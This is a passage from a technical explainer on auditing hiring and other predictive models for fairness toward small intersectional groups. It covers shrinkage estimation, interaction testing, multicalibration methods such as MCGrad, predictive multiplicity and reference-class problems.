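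With one client's data, SureMap was always competitive with earlier methods and sometimes much better. Adding data from other clients, even just one, made its estimates more accurate in every setting tested. SureMap with this added data was also the only approach that consistently beat both raw rates and giving every group the overall average.

This is the most useful kind of borrowing for the twelve women because the extra evidence can come from women with the same four attributes, so there is no need to assume that their treatment is the sum of separate effects. The estimate still depends on the tool treating such women similarly at different employers, which it may not do if each employer has its own version.

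Some methods adjust how much they borrow from similar groups. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) compared one such method with a standard hierarchical model in simulations of educational tests for subgroups within US states. When the simulated groups followed a common pattern, the standard model was more precise but overconfident. The adaptive method's 95% intervals contained the true value more often, especially for the smallest groups. But in extremely small groups, heavy borrowing increased the error if the source group differed from the target, and data from only twelve people provide little evidence about whether the groups differ.

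### Cases without a known outcome

An auditor measuring error rates may have a model's predictions for many members of a group but know the true outcome, or label, for only a few. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) proposes a way to use the members without labels. The auditor learns from the labelled members how the outcome relates to the model's score and other information within the group. She uses that relationship to fill in the missing outcomes, then averages over all the unlabelled members to estimate the group's error rates.

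The gain in precision depends on how well the evaluator can predict the missing outcomes. Suppose a hospital has predictions for 300 patients in a group and confirmed diagnoses for a random 30 of them. If the other information about the patients explains half of the variation in the model's errors, the estimated error rate is about as precise as one based on 55 diagnoses. If it explains none of the variation, the 270 patients without diagnoses don't make the estimate more precise.

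*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) tested a related method on hospital records. Compared with using labelled data alone, the method reduced the error in performance estimates by a factor of 5.3 for groups defined by sex, 2.6 for race and 2.4 for age. Each of these groups is defined by a single attribute, so they have more labelled cases than groups defined by combinations of those attributes.

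Neither method can help with the twelve women's selection rate, because the auditor already knows all twelve decisions. For their error rates, she would have to learn the relationship from very few outcomes or use the one found in other groups. She would also have job performance data only for people the company hired, and the pattern among them may not hold for those it rejected.

### How shrinkage can hide a real interaction

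Hierarchical models and structured regression assume that people with a combination of attributes mostly resemble people who have only some of those attributes. This assumption is doubtful when a harm is specific to the combination. The hiring model that omitted an interaction between two traits relied on the same assumption, so an auditor who uses shrinkage may repeat the mistake she is trying to detect.

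Suppose the tool treats women, older people, disabled people and the women's ethnic group like everyone else, so the additive prediction is 50%. For applicants with all four attributes, its true selection rate is 25%. The sample happens to be perfectly representative, with 3 recommendations out of 12. In most other groups interactions are small, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Working in percentages for simplicity, the weight on the women's own data is

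$$w = \frac{0.05^2}{0.05^2 + 0.25/12} \approx 0.11,$$

and the estimate is 50% − 0.11 × 25 points, or about 47%. A real gap of 25 points has become a gap of less than 3. The impact ratio rises from 0.50 to 0.95, and the tool passes the four-fifths rule.

The result depends heavily on the assumed size of interactions:

| Standard deviation of interactions | Equivalent number of imaginary people | Estimate from 3 of 12 | Estimate from 300 of 1,200 |
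|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 625 | 49.5% | 33.6% |
| 5 points | 100 | 47.3% | 26.9% |
| 10 points | 25 | 41.9% | 25.5% |
| 20 points | 6 | 33.6% | 25.1% |

The model normally estimates this standard deviation from all the groups together, and the twelve women have almost no influence on it. Herlihy and colleagues use an empirical Bayes formula that weights each group in proportion to its size, so the women's gap adds 12 × 0.25² / 100,000, or 0.0000075, to a variance of 0.0025.

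The model also gives a narrower interval. With a standard deviation of 5 points, its 95% interval for the women runs from 38% to 57%, which excludes the true rate of 25%. The exact interval from the raw count, 5% to 57%, includes it. If a regulator required the company to show that the tool recommends at least 35% of every group, the company could meet that standard with the model's interval, even though the tool recommends only 25% of the women. Himmelreich and colleagues accept that Bayesian models may give more accurate estimates, but object that these models don't allow the same statistical analysis and ethical evaluation as a confidence interval.

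Large interactions occur, as the test of the British police's face search showed. If an auditor of that software had assumed a standard deviation of 1 percentage point for interactions, shrinkage would have reduced the estimate of the false positive rate for Black women from 9.9% to 1.7%.

Leckie and colleagues acknowledge that their preferred estimates are "biased towards additivity". They see a tension between this bias and the idea that combinations of identities produce distinct experiences. They say that researchers who care more about avoiding bias than about accuracy may prefer raw averages.

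### Testing for the interaction

One defense of shrinkage is that an auditor can test for interactions. Herlihy and colleagues do this by checking whether a regression with interactions fits significantly better than one with only separate effects. In an artificial version of the diabetes data, this test detected a 27-point interaction between age and race (p = 0.002), but that interaction affected middle-aged white patients, a large group. The test also indicated an interaction (p < 0.001) in data where the results depended only on patients' number of diagnoses.

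The test needs independent cases. Herlihy and colleagues applied it to five commercial speech recognition systems, using 4,282 recordings of 105 Black and white speakers. They found a significant interaction between race and gender when they treated each recording as a separate case, but not when they first averaged each speaker's results. They concluded that the data supported separate effects of race and gender but could not rule out an interaction.

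For a group of twelve, the test has the same low power as the ones in the previous section. The auditor can gain power by testing larger groups that include the twelve women. The company had about 600 disabled women over 55 from all ethnic groups. If the tool recommended 27% of them, she would have strong evidence of an interaction between sex, age and disability. A model that included this interaction would shrink the twelve women's rate towards 27% instead of 50%. With the same standard deviation of 5 points, the interval would run from about 17% to 37%. Borrowing data from the larger group would then reveal harm that the twelve women's own data could not establish.

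Bell, Holman and Jones (2019), in *Using Shrinkage in Multilevel Models to Understand Intersectionality*, recommend a similar procedure of adding all the two-way interactions to the model, then all the three-way ones, until no variation between groups remains to explain. In their simulations with 288 groups and no real effects, separate estimates wrongly flagged about 5% of groups and the hierarchical model flagged none. When the hierarchical model omitted a real interaction in the data, it wrongly flagged up to 1.8% of groups on average, because the extra variation weakened the shrinkage for every group. But the model doesn't shrink interactions added through this procedure, so adding more of them makes false alarms more likely.

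None of this helps if the harm affects only people with all four attributes. The auditor then needs data from other employers or a paired test with fictitious applicants.

### Choosing a method and reporting the result

Shrinkage suits an audit that has to estimate rates for all 140 groups, where accuracy across the whole list matters most. A hierarchical model is a sensible default, but structured regression is better if the auditor has useful explanatory variables. If she has no data on related groups, she can use a Dirichlet prior centred on the overall rate. Adding unlabelled cases is worthwhile when she has many predictions but outcomes are expensive to establish. To judge whether the tool harms people with one particular combination of attributes, she should start with the raw count.

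Shrunk estimates are also unsuitable for measuring the gap between the best-off and worst-off groups because they understate it, whereas raw rates exaggerate it. If 140 groups have 30 members each and their true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, the shrunk rates would have a standard deviation of about 2 points.

An audit report should name the groups that supplied the borrowed data, explain how the auditor chose the amount of shrinkage, and give the results of any interaction tests. It should also show what the adjustment did to each small group. For the twelve women, the entry could look like this:

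| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Raw count | 3 of 12 recommended (25%) |
| 95% interval from the raw count | 5% to 57% |
| Prediction from separate attributes | 50% |
| Adjusted estimate | 47% |
| 95% interval for the adjusted estimate | 38% to 57% |
| Weight on the group's own data | 11% |
| Adjusted estimate if interactions are twice as large | 42% |

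## Correcting a model with multicalibration

Better estimates can help an auditor find the groups that a model scores inaccurately, but they don't change anyone's score. Multicalibration is a standard for the scores, and a developer can use a fairly simple procedure to correct a model that fails it. The procedure can fix errors in groups with hundreds of members, but it can do very little for a group as small as the twelve women.

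### What multicalibration requires

Write $s_i$ for the hiring tool's score for applicant $i$ and $p_i$ for her true chance of doing the job well, given everything in her application. In the definition of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, the tool is multicalibrated at tolerance $\alpha$ if, for every group $g$ in a chosen collection and every score $v$,

$$\bigl|\operatorname{average}(p_i : i \in g,\ s_i = v) - v\bigr| \le \alpha.$$

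With a tolerance of 5 points, disabled women who score 30% must have an average chance between 25% and 35%. The same must hold for disabled women at every other score, and for every other group in the collection.

The definition exempts a share $\alpha$ of each group, so that a model doesn't fail because of errors at a score only a few members share. This exemption can cover everyone with a rare combination of attributes. The twelve women make up 2% of the roughly 600 disabled women over 55, so the tool could be wrong about all twelve and still meet the standard for the larger group. To protect them, the developer has to list them as a separate group.

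Three other standards resemble multicalibration but allow different errors:

| Standard | What has to match | An error it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration overall | Scores and outcomes, among everyone with the same score | Scores too low for one group and too high for another |
| Multiaccuracy | Average score and average outcome in each group | Scores too low for some members of a group and too high for others |
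| Equal error rates | False positive and false negative rates across groups | Scores too high for everyone |
| Multicalibration | Scores and outcomes, among members of each group with the same score | Errors in groups outside the collection |

Multiaccuracy is a weaker condition than multicalibration. It requires only that a tool's average score be right for each group. If every member of a group has a 50% chance of doing well, a tool that scores half of them at 100% and the other half at 0% is multiaccurate for that group, even though it gives opposite scores to people with identical chances.

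### Lazy or unlucky

If an auditor finds some applicants who did better than their scores predicted, the learning algorithm may have been "lazy", as Hébert-Johnson and colleagues put it, giving everyone in a larger group the group's average without searching for its stronger members. It is also possible that the applicants were lucky.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues count a set of people as a group only if a developer could have picked them out beforehand from the data. Disabled women with a career gap count because a short rule identifies them, while the applicants who turned out to do well don't, because nobody could have known who they were. The developer chooses a family of rules, such as all combinations of four attributes, and the collection contains every sufficiently large group that one of the rules describes. The rules can use any information in the application, not only protected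 attributes.

A richer family of rules gives stronger protection. If half the members of a group are certain to succeed and half are certain to fail, a model that scores everyone at 50% is perfectly calibrated for the group as a whole. Multicalibration allows these scores unless a rule in the family separates the two halves, in which case it requires scores near 100% for the half that will succeed and near 0% for the half that will fail.

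### Why equal error rates are a different goal

Subgroup fairness and most of the other measures discussed earlier require similar rates across groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that unequal error rates do not necessarily indicate discrimination. In their example, a forecaster working a year ahead gives each of ten days in city A an 80% chance of rain and each of ten days in city B a 20% chance. It then rains on eight of the days in A and two in B.

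The forecasts were as accurate as possible, because nothing distinguished a city's dry days from its wet ones in advance. But a person who cancelled a picnic whenever the forecast exceeded 50% would have cancelled on both of city A's dry days and none of city B's eight, a false positive rate of 100% in A and 0% in B. Equalising these rates would therefore have made the forecasts worse. Except in special cases, such as perfect prediction, a model can't both be calibrated in each group and have equal error rates across groups.

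Their medical example is Tay-Sachs disease, which is rare in general but much more common among Ashkenazi Jews. Multicalibration requires a company that predicts genetic disorders to look for accurate predictions within both the Ashkenazi and non-Ashkenazi groups, even if more Ashkenazi customers then receive a false warning. The company shouldn't rely on ancestry alone, or lower its estimates for Ashkenazi customers to match the false positive rate of other customers.

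### Correcting one band of scores at a time

The correction procedure needs a set of people with known outcomes whom the developer didn't use to train the model. It works as follows:

1. Start from the model's scores, or from 50% for everyone.
2. Divide the scores into narrow bands.
3. In each band of each group, compare the average score with the share of people who had the outcome. Skip bands with too few people.
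4. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, add the difference to the score of everyone in that band of that group.
5. Repeat until no band needs correcting.

Suppose a model gives 3,000 disabled applicants a score of 30%, and 900 of them would do well. The scores are calibrated for disabled applicants as a whole. But 500 of the 1,000 women in this group would do well, compared with only 400 of the 2,000 men. Because disabled women with a score of 30% do well 50% of the time, the procedure raises their scores by 20 percentage points.

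That correction exposes another error. The disabled applicants who still score 30% are now all men, and only 20% of them would do well. The procedure lowers their scores by 10 points on its next pass. The developer has to keep repeating the check because groups overlap, and changing the scores of one can leave another miscalibrated.

The process has to end because every correction reduces the mean squared error. Among the 1,000 women, who make up 1% of the applicants, this error falls from 0.29 to 0.25. In general, correcting a band that contains a share $m$ of all applicants lowers the overall error by

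$$m \times (\text{outcome rate} - \text{average score})^2 = 0.01 \times (0.50 - 0.30)^2 = 0.0004.$$

Each correction reduces the error, which can't fall below zero, so the number of corrections is limited. If every applicant starts with a prediction of 50%, the error begins at 0.25. If the developer corrects only gaps of at least 10 percentage points in bands with at least 0.1% of applicants, each correction reduces the error by at least 0.00001, and the procedure stops after at most 25,000 corrections.

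The same arithmetic explains why accuracy doesn't suffer. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a developer can apply the procedure to any existing model and keep its scores about as accurate as before, or make them more accurate. If the procedure changes the scores a lot, they must become more accurate. Equalising selection rates offers no such guarantee. The proof concerns mean squared error, though, and assumes enough data for the observed outcome rates to be close to the true ones.

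Reusing the same data for every step makes that assumption harder to satisfy. The bands change whenever the scores change, so what the developer checks next depends on which chance patterns she has already corrected. Collecting fresh data for each step would solve the problem but would be very expensive. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead use a technique from differential privacy. Their procedure receives a band's outcome rate only if its current estimate is clearly wrong, and the rate it receives includes some random noise. This limits how closely the corrections can follow the peculiarities of one sample.

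Computing time also limits multicalibration, because finding a miscalibrated group in a large collection is, in the worst case, as hard as finding an unfairly treated group, the problem Kearns and colleagues studied.

### How much data a small group needs

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues calculate how many people with known outcomes are enough for the procedure to work on new applicants. If the smallest group has mass $\gamma$ and the collection contains $K$ groups, the number is proportional to

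$$\frac{\log K}{\alpha^{11/2}\,\gamma^{3/2}}.$$

Doubling the number of groups adds little to the data requirement, because the formula contains only the logarithm of that number. Group size matters far more, since a smallest group that is ten times smaller requires about 32 times as much data ($10^{3/2}$). For the twelve women, who make up 0.012% of applicants, the formula gives about 760 times as much as for a group with 1% of applicants. Multiaccuracy needs less data, because its requirement grows only tenfold when the smallest group is ten times smaller. These figures are upper bounds, so less data may be enough in practice.

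Correcting a model's scores using only twelve people's results can make the scores less accurate. Suppose the company has hired twelve such women and knows how they performed. If their true success rate is 50%, the observed rate will typically be off by about 14 points. Replacing the model's score with the observed rate therefore improves accuracy on average only if the model was off by more than 14 points. If the model scored these women at 40%, it was off by only 10 points, so leaving the score alone would be better.

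For the 600 disabled women over 55, the break-even error is only 2 points. If the developer has outcomes for all of them, she can add this larger group to the collection and reliably correct the model's predictions for it. That would help the twelve women if the predictions are wrong for older disabled women in general, but not if the error is specific to their ethnic group.

In practice she won't, because the company has outcomes only for the people it hired. In a group of 600 applicants, that may be only a few dozen people.

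### Tolerances that shrink or vanish with group size

Later researchers have defined the error of a multicalibrated model in several ways, and the choice decides whether a small group counts at all. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGRAD*, compare three kinds of limit. The first applies to a group's gap multiplied by its mass, the second to the gap multiplied by the square root of the mass, and the third to the gap itself. With a limit of 0.01, a group's average score could differ from its true success rate by the following amounts:

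| What the limit applies to | Group of 10,000 in 100,000 | Group of 1,000 | Group of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap × mass | 10 points | 100 points | Any amount |
| Gap × square root of mass | 3.2 points | 10 points | 91 points |
| Gap alone | 1 point | 1 point | 1 point |

Only the version in the last row protects the twelve women, and no company has the data to meet it for them. Tax and colleagues note that developers can satisfy the square-root version under the same requirements as the weaker version in the first row, so developers have little reason to use the weaker one.

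Much of the theory nevertheless uses the first kind. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) measures a group's error by adding up the gaps in all its score bands:

$$\text{error}_g = \sum_v m_{g,v}\,\bigl|v - \text{outcome rate}_{g,v}\bigr|,$$

where $m_{g,v}$ is the share of the whole population that belongs to $g$ and has score $v$. The model's error is that of its worst group. No gap can exceed 1, so a group's error can't exceed its mass. The twelve women can contribute at most 0.00012, even if the tool gives all of them a score of 0% and all of them would succeed. A model with a tolerance of 0.01 could do exactly that.

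The paper settles how much data this version requires in the worst case. If the number of groups can grow as the tolerance $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the amount of data grows as $1/\varepsilon^3$, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the tolerance therefore takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for calibration overall. By the same measure, the amount of data in the known guarantee for the 2018 procedure grows as $1/\varepsilon^7$, so halving the tolerance would take 128 times as much.

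The best known methods achieve the inverse cube by drawing some scores at random, so two identical applicants could receive different scores, which an employer would find hard to defend. The paper proves that no method can do better in the worst case, with or without randomness, and that the difficulty appears even in very simple data with few groups.

A fixed list of groups is an exception. The groups divide the population into a fixed number of cells, however they overlap, such as the 140 combinations of sex, ethnicity, age band and disability. A developer can give everyone in a cell the cell's average outcome, and the data requirement then grows only as $1/\varepsilon^2$. This satisfies the definition, but the tool would repeat the lazy learner's approach on a smaller scale, ignoring qualifications and scoring applicants only by their demographic cell. A developer who wants useful scores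 has to correct an existing model instead.

Models that predict more than one quantity need still more data. In *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) give the example of a hospital that predicts how long patients will stay, how much their stays will vary, and how likely a very long stay is compared with a short one. For $k$ linked quantities ($k \geq 2$), the data needed for a tolerance of $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^{k+2}$. For the hospital's three quantities, halving the tolerance takes about 32 times as much data.

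These results describe worst-case data, so they don't give the number of records a particular company needs. A developer can calculate that number directly. To estimate the success rate of women with the same combination of attributes as the twelve to within 10 percentage points, she needs outcomes for about 100 such women, which is how many there would be among 800,000 applicants.

### Measuring the error in noisy groups

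After correcting a model, the developer has to check whether its performance on the worst group has improved. The largest error in any group is an unreliable measure of this, because the smallest groups produce the largest errors by chance.

In *Measuring multi-calibration*, Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) propose a measure that allows for this. Within each group, they sort people by score and add up the differences between outcomes and scores. They find the range of scores where the total is furthest from zero and divide that total by the size of the group. This avoids choosing a width for score bands, a choice that can change the result. They then divide each group's figure by the noise expected if the scores were perfect, rescale it so that the figure for the whole population stays the same, and report the largest.

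Guy and colleagues tested the measure on a model that predicts which of 134,094 Californian households own a tablet computer. They adjusted its scores with *isotonic regression*, a standard method that ignores groups and replaces the scores with new ones in the same order, apart from ties. The error for the whole population fell from 0.057 to 0.004, and the worst group's error on the new measure fell from 0.057 to 0.017. Without the allowance for noise, the worst group's error appeared to rise from 0.41 to 0.53. Chance alone would have produced an error of about 0.2 in the groups responsible for those figures, so Guy and colleagues regard the measure as useless without the allowance.

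The adjustment gives a small group less influence, roughly in proportion to the square root of its size. If scores of around 50% were too low by 25 points for all twelve women, their group would contribute only about 0.003 to the measure. That is reasonable given the evidence, since a gap of that size among twelve people is barely larger than chance would produce. But a developer who used the measure as a target would have almost no reason to work on the women's scores. Guy and colleagues say that the measure draws attention to large groups first and to smaller ones as the large errors disappear.

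### When correction helps

The first broad experimental study suggested that many models hardly need correcting. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran correction algorithms more than 45,000 times on images, text and tables of personal data. For each data set they defined 10 to 20 groups, such as Black women or married people over 60, and measured the calibration error of the group with the largest error.

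On tables of data, which most hiring and lending tools use, models that were well calibrated overall also tended to be well calibrated within groups. In a survey of medical spending with about 11,000 people, the 2018 procedure raised the worst-group error of a small neural network from 0.086 to 0.104, a difference within the margin of error. The procedure helped models that started out badly calibrated. It cut the worst-group error of *naive Bayes*, a simple method that treats each attribute as independent evidence, from 0.287 to 0.104. Isotonic regression cut the same error to 0.122 without using groups.

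The results for images and text were better. In one set of medical images, the procedure reduced the worst-group error of a large model from 0.07 to 0.02. It improved five of the six combinations of model and data set. Isotonic regression could still match or beat the procedure, as it did for a model that detects toxic comments.

Hansen and colleagues also found that results depended heavily on the settings, and that developers might have to try many before finding ones that work. Any data set aside for the correction also can't be used to train the model. For a neural network trained on mortgage applications, the setting with the lowest worst-group error used 40% of the training data for the correction and reduced accuracy by about 2%. In theory, multicalibration shouldn't reduce accuracy, but the theory applies to a model that has already been trained, so it doesn't cover the effect of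 training on fewer records.

Tax and colleagues, who work mostly at Meta, dispute two of these conclusions. They say their own method, MCGrad, improves multicalibration without reducing accuracy, and that isotonic regression doesn't do nearly as well. They compared the methods on 11 public data sets with between 11,000 and 3.2 million records. The table shows the average reduction in multicalibration error, using a measure that allows for noise:

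| Method | Large set of automatically generated groups | Short list of named groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% |
| An earlier method based on decision trees | 11.9% | 51% |
| The 2018 procedure | 1.4% | 36% |
| Isotonic regression | 9.6% | 16% |

MCGrad's lead is large only for the automatically generated groups. The other two multicalibration methods correct the groups on the short list and aren't designed to improve any others, while MCGrad searches for errors without being given a list of groups. The first column therefore matters more to an auditor concerned about combinations that nobody listed.

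Data set size explains part of the disagreement with Hansen and colleagues, whose tabular data sets had at most about 200,000 records. MCGrad reduced the error by 93% on one of the two largest data sets, but by only 4% on one with 30,000 records and 2.8% on the medical survey. The measure counts statistical evidence of error, and small data sets contain little of it to remove. Guy and colleagues, several of whom also worked on MCGrad, found isotonic regression competitive in their tests. A company with a few thousand records could reasonably try isotonic regression first.

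### MCGrad at Meta

MCGrad uses *gradient boosting*, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The developer specifies attributes, such as age and country, rather than groups. The main idea is to give the trees the model's current score as an additional attribute, so that a branch can isolate, say, disabled women who score between 25% and 35% and adjust their scores, much like one step of the 2018 procedure. The adjusted scores become the input for another round. On some of the largest public data sets, the method ran for more than 20 rounds.

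Tax and colleagues report that Meta uses MCGrad in hundreds of models, which together make more than a million predictions per second. On one of the company's platforms, they tested it on 27 models that already used *Platt scaling*, a standard correction that fits a single curve to everyone's scores. In live comparisons, MCGrad did significantly better on 24 of the 27, and Meta adopted the new versions. On a second platform, it improved log loss for 88.7% of about 120 models. Some of the others had worse results, which the researchers attribute mostly to engineers' mistakes in setting up the training and test data.

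These are the strongest results so far from real use, but Tax and colleagues published only overall results for the production models, with none by group. They used measures such as log loss and how well the scores separated people with the outcome from those without it. The tests therefore show that correcting many groups at once can improve a model, but not who benefited. The researchers report that engineers would accept the method only if it took little effort and didn't risk harming overall performance, and that many engineers struggled to say which groups deserved protection.

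The default settings also exclude very small groups. Each branch must end with at least 160 training records, and the company would need about 1.3 million records to have 160 from women with the same four attributes as the twelve. A second rule requires the sum of $s(1-s)$ over everyone in the branch, where $s$ is the current score, to be at least 20. A branch therefore needs more people when their scores are extreme: 80 people with scores of 50%, but about 420 with scores of 5%. Without this rule, a branch could by chance contain only people who failed, and the method would push their scores towards zero. A developer can relax both rules, but would then be correcting noise.

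More rounds of correction don't always help. In *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting*, Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, the error on the training data shrinks towards zero as rounds are added. Quadrupling the number of rounds halves their upper limit on the error in the best round. But on new data, the error can fall and then rise again. They tested a version of the method that predicts numerical values, using five data sets. The error was lowest within two rounds on the three data sets with at most 2,000 records, and at around the sixth round on the two with more than 20,000. On the smaller data sets, it later rose by up to about a third.

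MCGrad deals with this by setting some records aside and stopping when log loss on them no longer improves. If the first round makes log loss worse, the method returns the original scores. This protects average performance, but the twelve women would make up 0.012% of the records set aside, so a round that made their scores much worse would usually pass the check if it helped other people slightly. Tax and colleagues add that the safeguard may fail if the population changes after training, for example when an employer starts recruiting in a new region.

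### Biased outcomes pass through untouched

Multicalibration treats the recorded outcomes as the truth, so it can't correct records that underrate a group. It can even make accurate scores wrong by adjusting them to match those records.

In the earlier example, 70 of 100 older disabled women do the job well, but supervisors record only 50 successes. A model that has learned mostly from other employees might give these women a score of 70%, which happens to be correct. When the developer adds the group to the collection, the procedure lowers all of their scores to 50%, because they are 20 points above the recorded success rate. This reduces the group's mean squared error by 0.04 when measured against the records, but increases it by 0.04 when measured against the women's real performance.

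Adding more groups makes this worse. If the collection contained only two broad groups, women and disabled people, the supervisors' prejudice against one small group would barely change the scores. If the collection also includes that small group, the procedure can reproduce the prejudice in the group's scores. Finer groups let multicalibration correct a model's mistakes about people with a combination of attributes, but they also let it copy the mistakes of the supervisors who judged those people.

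A developer who knows how the labels went wrong can sometimes correct the model. In *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, Futami and Ishida (2026) note that earlier methods need a correct label for every person, and they develop methods that work with weaker information. In one case, the developer has a sample of confirmed successes, a separate sample of people whose outcomes are unknown, and the overall success rate. If 60,000 of 100,000 people would succeed and a group makes up 0.5% of the confirmed successes, the group should contain about 300 people who would succeed. The developer can compare that number with the sum of the group's scores, and do the same within each score band.

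This works if the confirmed successes are typical of all successes, which they aren't when supervisors are biased. If supervisors recognise good work by members of this group only five-sevenths as often as good work by others, the estimate falls from 300 to about 214, and the method again pushes the scores down. To correct for the bias, the developer would have to know how much more often supervisors overlook good work by this group. She should find out before adding the group to the collection, for instance with the blind assessments suggested earlier.

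Accurate outcome data can also reflect an unfair history. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that, in their lender example, members of a group may earn less because of past discrimination and therefore be less likely to repay. Perfectly multicalibrated scores would then correctly predict lower repayment for that group. The researchers accept that preferential treatment may be right in such cases, and suggest that a developer could first make the scores accurate and then deliberately adjust the decisions. Repayment data cannot determine how large that adjustment should be.

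## Deciding about one person the model has seldom seen

An auditor measures rates in groups, but the company has to decide about one applicant at a time. One of the nine women whom the hiring tool rejected had a two-year career gap on her application because of surgery. To say that the tool misjudged her, someone has to know how likely she was to do the job well.

### One woman, many success rates

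Suppose a disabled woman over 55 with a career gap applies for a job. The company's records show that 62% of women did the job well, as did 66% of people over 55, 48% of disabled people and 41% of people with a career gap. All four figures are correct, and philosophers call the question of which one to use for her the *reference class problem*. A narrower group uses more of the information about her, but a group that matches her on everything contains only her, and she has no record in the job.

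In *On Individual Risk* (2014), the statistician Philip Dawid considers a man called Sam who wants to know his risk of dying within a year. A life insurer can find people who match Sam on age, sex, smoking and a few other habits, and use their death rate. A different list of attributes gives a different rate. If the rate settled as the list grew, the insurer could call the final value Sam's own risk. Dawid sees little evidence that it does, and such evidence would be hard to gather because fewer people match Sam as the list grows, until only he is left.

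Estimates based on different kinds of groups can also conflict. To estimate the chance that a student will fail a statistics exam, a teacher could use how often he fails other exams or how often other students fail statistics. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, reviews evidence that valid medical risk models can likewise produce very different risk estimates for the same patient.

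Some definitions of fairness assume that each person has a single true risk. Under one of them, an insurance premium is fair if it equals the customer's own expected claims. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that nobody can test whether a premium meets this standard, because an insurer can calculate only the average claims of a group the customer belongs to.

Calibration within groups doesn't solve the problem either. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) cites the philosopher Alan Hájek, who found that the problem arises in some form for all the leading accounts of what probability means. The paper argues that anyone who reads a calibrated score as a person's own probability assumes, without defending the assumption, that the right group for that person is known. The employer can still defend one group as more relevant than another. For the woman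 with the career gap, people who took time off for surgery are a better comparison than everyone with a gap.

### When equally accurate models disagree about her

Developers face a version of the same problem, called *predictive multiplicity*, when several models are about equally accurate overall but give some people different predictions. Two models that are each wrong about 20% of applicants could disagree about 40% of them if their errors fall on entirely different people. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found such disagreements about individual patients in several medical tasks, between models whose overall performance was statistically indistinguishable.

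The most detailed figures come from Catalonia, where prison staff have used a risk assessment tool called RisCanvi since 2009. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built 78 alternative models that predict whether someone will return to prison within five years of release. They tested the models on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random gave the same prediction for a given person 91% of the time, but all 78 gave the same prediction for only about 70% of the people. For the other 30%, or roughly 560 people, the prediction depended on which model the prison service happened to choose.

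This is much better than the worst case under their formula, in which 78 models that were each wrong about 35% of people would agree only 54% of the time. The models shared most of their mistakes and mostly disagreed about people whose scores were close to the threshold. Disagreement in this study was therefore mainly a sign of a borderline score, which is different from a rare combination of attributes. Women made up only 655 of the 17,542 releases in the full data set, so the study provides little evidence about small groups of women. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) cites other research, which found that disagreement disproportionately affects people from minority groups.

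### Using a disagreement to improve a model

If two models disagree about many people, the data can show that at least one of them is wrong. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) prove this in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*. Suppose the models' scores differ by more than $\varepsilon$ for a share $\alpha$ of the population. Split these people according to which model scores them higher. One of the two parts contains at least $\alpha/2$ of the population, and the models' average scores for that part differ by more than $\varepsilon$. The actual success rate must then be at least $\varepsilon/2$ away from one of the averages. If the developer shifts that model's scores by the size of its error, its mean squared error falls by at least

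$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\alpha\varepsilon^2}{8}.$$

Suppose two hiring models differ by more than 20 points on 5,000 of 100,000 applicants. Model A gives the higher score to 2,500 of them, averaging 60% where model B averages 35%. If 40% of such people do well, the developer lowers A's scores for them by 20 points. Multicalibration makes the same kind of correction, but here the models' disagreement defines the group. The developer repeats the correction until the models differ by more than 20 points on less than a chosen share of applicants.

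The procedure ends quickly in practice. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, ran it 4,517 times on standard data sets. It never took more than seven rounds, although the theory allowed for hundreds or thousands. In nearly all cases, no disagreements of more than 20 points remained.

The proof guarantees very little for people with rare combinations. The twelve women make up 0.012% of applicants, so two models can disagree completely about all of them and still satisfy any realistic limit. Behzad and colleagues also prove that if one model is accurate for a minority group, reconciling it with a less accurate model preserves that accuracy within a margin. However, the group must make up at least $\sqrt{4\varepsilon + 3\alpha}$ of the population. At the settings in their experiments ($\varepsilon = 0.2$, $\alpha = 0.05$), that is 97%.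 With both settings at 1%, it is still 26%.

The models can also agree and still be wrong. Roth and colleagues say that their procedure guarantees agreement but not truth. If it rains on half of all days, the records fit both a world where every day had a 50% chance of rain and a world where each day's weather was certain in advance. Two hiring models that leave out the same interaction will agree about an older disabled woman and both score her too low.

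Some methods for making models agree could remove the evidence that a person was an exception. Haghighat and colleagues propose three such methods. One finds training records whose outcome contradicts the average prediction of all the good models, treats those outcomes as errors, and reverses them before the developer retrains the models. This makes sense for clerical mistakes. But if the models predicted that an older disabled woman would fail at a job and she did it well, the method would change her success to a failure, and the new models would learn to predict failure for people like her.

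Roth and colleagues use an imaginary man called Kasey to discuss what to do about people whose predictions are still in dispute. Two reconciled models agree about 99% of people but not about him. Roth and colleagues can't say what his true probability is, but they argue that so few people are in his position that it is practical for the decision-maker to treat them differently, either by sending their cases to a panel of experts or by using whichever prediction is better for them.

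### Detecting unfamiliar applicants

An operator has to identify unusual people before it can treat them differently. A case is *out of distribution* if it is unlike those in the model's training data, so that nobody has tested the model's accuracy on such cases. The simplest detector checks each field of an application and flags any value that appears in fewer than, say, 1% of records. It would not flag the woman with the career gap, whose combination of four attributes is rare, because even the rarest single attribute, her ethnic group, is shared by 2% of applicants.

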